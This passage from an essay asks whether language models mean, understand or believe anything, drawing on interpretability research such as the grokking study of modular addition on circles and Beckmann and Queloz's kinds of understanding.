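Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' output is meaningless because the models lack the intentions that speakers have. They imagine that Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but it is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the cricket bat, yet what she said seems false. They conclude that her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. Without such an intention, they argue, nothing determines what "bat" means in a model's output.

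They don't require Sita to think about her intention. She only needs separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and a thought containing the animal concept must explain why she spoke. They deny that a model has anything similar, partly because it always converts the token "bat" into the same list of numbers.

That is true only of the first list. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens, so "bat" can end up with different numbers after "cricket" than after "cave". Researchers have found internal states that explain what a model writes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model asked about a different symptom. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own undemanding standard, such a state could be part of an intention if it is really about preeclampsia.

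They doubt this too. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English* could receive the same text as a model trained on English and end up with the same parameters, so its parameters can't determine what its words mean. But many philosophers hold that what we mean also depends on things outside us. Someone who has picked up the name "Peano" from a website refers to whoever the website was about, even if nothing in their head identifies him. On this view, the two models could have identical parameters and still mean different things, because their training texts are about different things. The argument from intentions therefore depends on the dispute about content and doesn't settle it separately.

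### Three kinds of understanding

The second claim was that a system which handles symbols by their form grasps nothing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. They then look for connections of three kinds inside language models:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
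- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts in line with the facts, for example the bridge with San Francisco. It also includes keeping track of a situation as it changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that yields them all.

For the first kind, a feature must respond specifically to the bridge, since a feature for famous landmarks would also respond to it. The researchers who found the feature checked that its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. They also fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model usually answers that it has no physical form, but this time it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

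For the second kind, Beckmann and Queloz point to the small networks that process each token separately within a layer. An active feature for the bridge can activate features for San Francisco and for 1937, the year the bridge opened. Experiments that changed these networks suggest that models recall much of their factual knowledge there. This comes closest to a stored belief, because the connection is accurate only if the bridge is in San Francisco. But a clerk's card index also links names with places, and it can be wrong in much the same way. Unlike the index, the model can recognise the bridge under a new description and use the connection to work out something else.

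The third kind matters most for Searle's argument, because the man in his room only follows rules he is given. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example of this kind is a network that learned a rule nobody had given it.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. Sums start again from 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 55 + 71 is 13 (126 − 113). The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol that didn't indicate its size or order.

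There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, as you would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues analysed the network's parameters and activations. They found that it represented each number as a position on a circle. If 113 steps make one full turn, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. A full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113, so the network doesn't need a separate subtraction step.

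The network used five circles, on which each step is a different fraction of a turn, *k*/113, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. In radians, a step is *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), its horizontal and vertical positions on the circle, and does the same for *b*. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

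sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score on each circle:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The cosine of 0 is 1, its highest value, so the right answer scores 1 on every circle. The network adds up the five scores and picks the answer with the highest total. The table shows some of the scores for 55 + 71, assuming for simplicity that all five circles count equally.

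| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

One circle wouldn't be enough. If the network used only the circle on which 113 steps make a single turn, 14 would score 0.998, almost as high as 13. On the circle with *k* = 14, 21 nearly ties with 13. No wrong answer scores well on all five circles. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and 110, with totals of about 2.6.

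This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, predictions on sums outside the training set improved slightly. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others improved it a little.

They also measured how the circles developed during training. The network first memorised its sums, then gradually built the method based on circles while its accuracy on new sums stayed low. Its accuracy jumped only later, when a penalty on large parameters removed what it had memorised. Anyone who judged the network by its answers would have thought it was still memorising when most of the new method was already there.

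Other networks don't always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Researchers can also miss a simple method by using the wrong analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that its network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Networks that learned to multiply had seemed to use a far messier method than those that learned to add. The paper attributes this apparent messiness to an analysis suited to addition.

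### Does the network understand addition?

Beckmann and Queloz think the network meets philosophers' main conditions for understanding. It replaces thousands of separate facts with one principle, the principle is true, and relying on it gives the right answers to new sums.

A mechanical clock also adds on a circle, though, and nobody thinks it understands anything. If you move the hour hand nine hours past 12 and then another five, it points to 2. Beckmann and Queloz could say that a clockmaker built the principle into the clock, whereas the network learned it from examples. But a programmer who had read Nanda and colleagues' paper could write the same parameters by hand. On this answer, the handwritten network wouldn't understand addition, even though it added in exactly the same way as the trained one. Understanding would then depend on a system's history, as function does on Macdonald's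 view.

A better test of the difference is what else a system can do with the principle. A pupil who understands clock arithmetic can subtract, switch to a clock with 114 positions, and explain why 55 and 71 make 13. The network can't do any of this. It has a general method for one task, and the trigonometric identities describe how that method works, but the network can't use them for another purpose.

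The network is a counterexample to the simplest form of the second claim. It processes symbols purely by their form, yet it learned the structure behind a list of examples. It is not evidence for or against the first claim, because the same parameters would work equally well for 113 horses on a carousel. Like the scholars with their Linear A tablets, the network has found how the symbols fit together, but unlike them, it does not know that the symbols are numbers.

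### A committee of mechanisms

This small network had one task, and its training removed most of what it had memorised. Large language models keep their memorised answers and shortcuts and use them alongside better methods. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. The two routes Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 are a small example.

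In one experiment, researchers identified parameters whose removal hardly affected a model's average performance. Removing them mostly stopped the model from reciting its training text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text in front of it. This suggests that recitation and reasoning rely partly on different mechanisms.

Good and bad mechanisms can also compete within a model. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion was absurd, such as that some apples are institutions, because other mechanisms responded to the content. People make the same mistake, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that we can override our shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. They conclude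 that even a model with real understanding deserves less trust than its answers suggest, since we can't tell from an answer which mechanism produced it. This limits how far users can rely on the model, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the better mechanisms.

They also distinguish understanding a model acquired in training from the ability to find a new principle when it meets a new problem. Their test for this ability is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, and they write that models usually find it harder than people do. This is out of date for the first version of the test, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). A high score is some evidence that a model can find new principles, but it doesn't show how the model found the rules, which is the weakness Beckmann and Queloz describe.

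### Believing what one doesn't understand

People believe many things that they barely understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Lucy, who first hears of Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She believes it, although Gödel was the one who proved it. She knows nothing else about Peano and may have only a vague idea of what incompleteness is. So belief doesn't require the principled kind of understanding.

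Belief does seem to require some conceptual understanding. If Lucy had no idea that Peano was a person or that a proof shows something to be true, she might believe that the sentence on the website was true, but it would be odd to say that she believed what it meant. Davidson similarly asked whether a dog that knows nothing general about trees can think of anything as a tree.

A system can also have principled understanding without any beliefs. The network that adds on circles has a better method for its sums than most people would think of, but the case that it believes 55 and 71 make 13 is very weak, because its symbols could just as well stand for horses on a carousel.

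The first of the two claims therefore matters more for belief than the second. If Searle is right that symbols mean nothing to a system that handles them only by their form, then such a system has no beliefs, however well it has grasped the symbols' structure. If he is wrong, a system with limited understanding could still have beliefs. Most visitors to the Golden Gate Bridge believe that it is in San Francisco without understanding what holds it up, and a language model that connects the bridge with the city could do the same.
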